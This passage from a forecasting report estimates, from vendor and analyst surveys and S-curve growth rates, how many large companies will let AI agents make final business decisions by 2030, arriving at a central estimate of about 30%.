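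The survey closest in subject comes from Pathlock, which sells software for controlling access to business systems. SecurityBuzz's *AI Agents Approving Transactions Enterprises Can't See* reports that 28% of organizations in the survey let agents approve transactions and 36% had put agents into finance and accounting workflows. If the first group falls largely within the second, more than three-quarters of organizations using agents in finance let them approve transactions, which is hard to reconcile with other evidence that most use of agents in finance is still at the pilot stage. Some respondents may have counted agents that approve only what a fixed rule already allows, or permissions that nobody uses. Pathlock also benefits if companies worry about what their agents can do.

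The answer depends heavily on the question asked. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, though only 49% can audit everything their agents do. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. But acting without sign-off could mean sending a reminder or resetting a password, which few people would call a consequential decision.

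Surveys from mid-2025 found much more caution. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software at organizations with at least 250 employees. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, while 75% were at least piloting some kind of agent. So at most a fifth of the organizations with agents were pursuing full autonomy, and some of those were only considering it. In a vendor-sponsored survey of 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025, reported by Fortune (2025), 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore work.

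The difference between 2025 and 2026 may mean that companies became more willing to delegate as agents improved. It could equally come from the wording, since no two of these surveys asked the same question.

One reasonable estimate is a weighted average of RPA's 18%, Pathlock's 28% and VentureBeat's 56%. VentureBeat's figure should count twice as much as each of the others because it concerns real agents, describes a final decision without review, and includes plans, which matter for a forecast four years ahead. The result is (18 + 28 + 2 × 56) / 4, or about 40%. Equal weights would give 34%.

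### The combined estimate

Each entry in the table is the product of the two factors, which gives the share of large companies where an agent would make final decisions in at least one consequential function by the end of 2030.

| Share of scaling companies that hand over decisions | 52% scaling (ERP's rate) | 75% scaling (weighted) | 87% scaling (recent AI rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (RPA) | 9% | 14% | 16% |
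| 28% (Pathlock) | 15% | 21% | 24% |
| 40% (weighted) | 21% | 30% | 35% |
| 56% (VentureBeat) | 29% | 42% | 49% |

The central estimate is 30%. Switching from ERP's growth rate to the recent rate for AI multiplies the forecast by 1.7, while switching from RPA's share to VentureBeat's multiplies it by 3.1. The forecast therefore depends less on whether agents spread like ERP or like chatbots than on how many companies will let them make decisions, and there is far less evidence about the latter.

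Simple multiplication also assumes that companies that start scaling agents later will delegate as readily as those scaling them now. Later adopters are usually more cautious. If 40% of today's scaling companies handed over decisions but only 20% of the later ones did, the central estimate would fall from 30% to 23% (0.40 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.20). The estimate could also be too low, because the recent surveys describe what companies allowed or planned in 2026, and companies will have four more years to gain experience and use better models. If half the scaling companies handed over decisions by 2030, the estimate would be about 38%. No data show the size of either effect, so the central estimate includes neither.

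There is perhaps an 80% chance that the share will fall between 10% and 60%. The lower end is close to the most pessimistic combination in the table. The upper end is above the most optimistic one because the table contains only outcomes that earlier technologies and current surveys suggest. If 87% of large companies were scaling agents and 70% of those handed over decisions, the share would be 61%. A slump in investment would probably leave the share within the range. If scaling stopped at 45% and 40% of those companies handed over decisions, the share would be 18%. A drop-in remote worker of the kind Aschenbrenner described could push the share above 60%.

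The 80% is a judgment, since nobody can check how often ranges made this way turn out to be right. Sarma and colleagues found the same weakness in forecasts of when AI will match people at most work, because few of the predicted dates have arrived. They advise planners to prepare for several plausible outcomes instead of a single number. A company that sells audit tools for agents would face a very different market at 10% than at 60%, and a plan that works only at 30% would be fragile.

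The forecast also depends on how strictly adoption is defined. If a company counted as an adopter only when agents decided at least half of all cases in a consequential function, the share would be much lower than 30%. If any unreviewed action were enough, the share might already exceed 60%.

### Forecasts that are still open

Gartner predicted in 2025 that a third of business applications would include agents by 2028. That is plausible, but it depends on vendors adding agents to their products rather than on what customers delegate to them, so the calculation isn't directly relevant to it.

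Gartner's other prediction for 2028, that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own, is much more ambitious. With the same weights, about 62% of large companies would be scaling agents by the end of 2028. If 40% of those had given agents final authority in some consequential function, which is generous for a date two years earlier, that would be about 25% of large companies. Assuming agents made no decisions elsewhere, they would have to make 60% of the decisions at those companies to reach 15% overall. One function is unlikely to account for that many of a company's decisions.

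Gartner's forecast could still be right if "day-to-day work decisions" include trivial ones, such as which folder to put an email in. Agents could make millions of such decisions at companies that never let them handle payments. For consequential decisions, the calculation does not support 15% by 2028.

In the same release, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. Companies can cancel many projects and still adopt agents quickly. Suppose a company runs five independent projects, each with a 40% chance of cancellation. The chance that it cancels all five is only about 1%, so it will almost certainly have at least one working agent. There is no reliable cancellation rate for past IT projects to compare with Gartner's.

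One reason Gartner gave for its cancellation forecast in June 2025 was that models weren't mature enough to pursue complex business goals by themselves. That reason is much weaker now because models have improved enormously. Costs and unclear value remain problems, and many companies were already hesitant. In Gartner's January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, 19% reported significant investment in agents and 42% a conservative amount, while 31% were waiting or unsure. The calculation is compatible with the cancellation forecast but doesn't directly support it. Checking the forecast would also require a list of projects, including pilots that companies dropped without telling anyone.

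Two Deloitte forecasts include the figure 74%. In the first, 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027. If moderate use means scaling, that looks too high, because the weighted growth rates give only about 53% of large companies by the end of that year. Reaching 74% would require a k of nearly 1.0, almost twice the recent rate for AI in the EU. If experiments and pilots also count, the forecast looks almost fulfilled already, since 73% of large organizations in McKinsey's 2026 survey had got at least that far.

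The second forecast is for 2030. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 74% of the leaders surveyed expected companies like theirs to have redesigned or rebuilt nearly half of their business processes around agents within four years, and 61% expected most of the agents they use to be generally autonomous, with human oversight. Both expectations go well beyond the central estimate, which requires an agent to decide alone in only one function. Rebuilding that many processes in four years would also be very fast compared with ERP rollouts.

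These leaders may be expecting too much, as McKinsey's respondents did when they predicted job cuts. Deloitte also reports that about 80% of surveyed organizations lack mature governance for agents, including clear limits on the decisions an agent may make and records of what it has done. Companies could put those controls in place by 2030, but until they do, the 61% is better treated as a goal than as a forecast.

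The fastest published growth rate comes from *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), which uses an S-curve to project how agents could affect 236 occupations in five US regions. The paper assumes a growth rate (k) of 0.85 for the San Francisco Bay Area, 0.62 for Seattle, Austin and Boston, and 0.48 for New York. Because 0.85 is assumed for the region Gupta and Kumar expected to lead, it would be a poor choice for large companies in general.

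Gupta and Kumar chose these rates by judgment and checked them against two others. Their lower limit, 0.25, came from a curve fitted to McKinsey's figures for AI of all kinds. Their upper limit, about 2.1, was implied by Gartner's forecast that 40% of applications would have agents by the end of 2026. The upper limit therefore depends on another forecast, which is about vendors' products. A curve fitted to the share of job advertisements that mention AI gave only 0.13, but it fitted poorly, and job advertisements measure demand for workers rather than the use of agents.

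The paper's Bay Area curve also implies that adoption there had reached about 80% by mid-2026, twice the share of large organizations worldwide that said they were scaling agents. The Bay Area may well be that far ahead, but the paper includes no direct count of agents in use there.

Gupta and Kumar's results depended strongly on k. In the Bay Area, the share of occupations that passed the paper's threshold for moderate risk by 2027 was 2.5% with a k of 0.40, 70.8% with 0.85, and 87.3% with 1.20. They found almost no relationship between their risk scores and changes in employment from 2023 to 2024 (a correlation of −0.04). As they had predicted, industries with high scores did worse than health care in 2025, but interest rates and hiring after the pandemic could also explain that.

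A k of 0.85 is conceivable for a single year, since agents spread among large organizations at about 0.7 between 2025 and 2026. It would be remarkable for that rate to last until the end of 2030, and none of the four technologies in the comparison supports it. Even then, about 97% of large companies would be scaling agents, and if 40% of those let an agent decide alone, the overall share doing so would be about 39%, only 9 percentage points above the central estimate of 30%.
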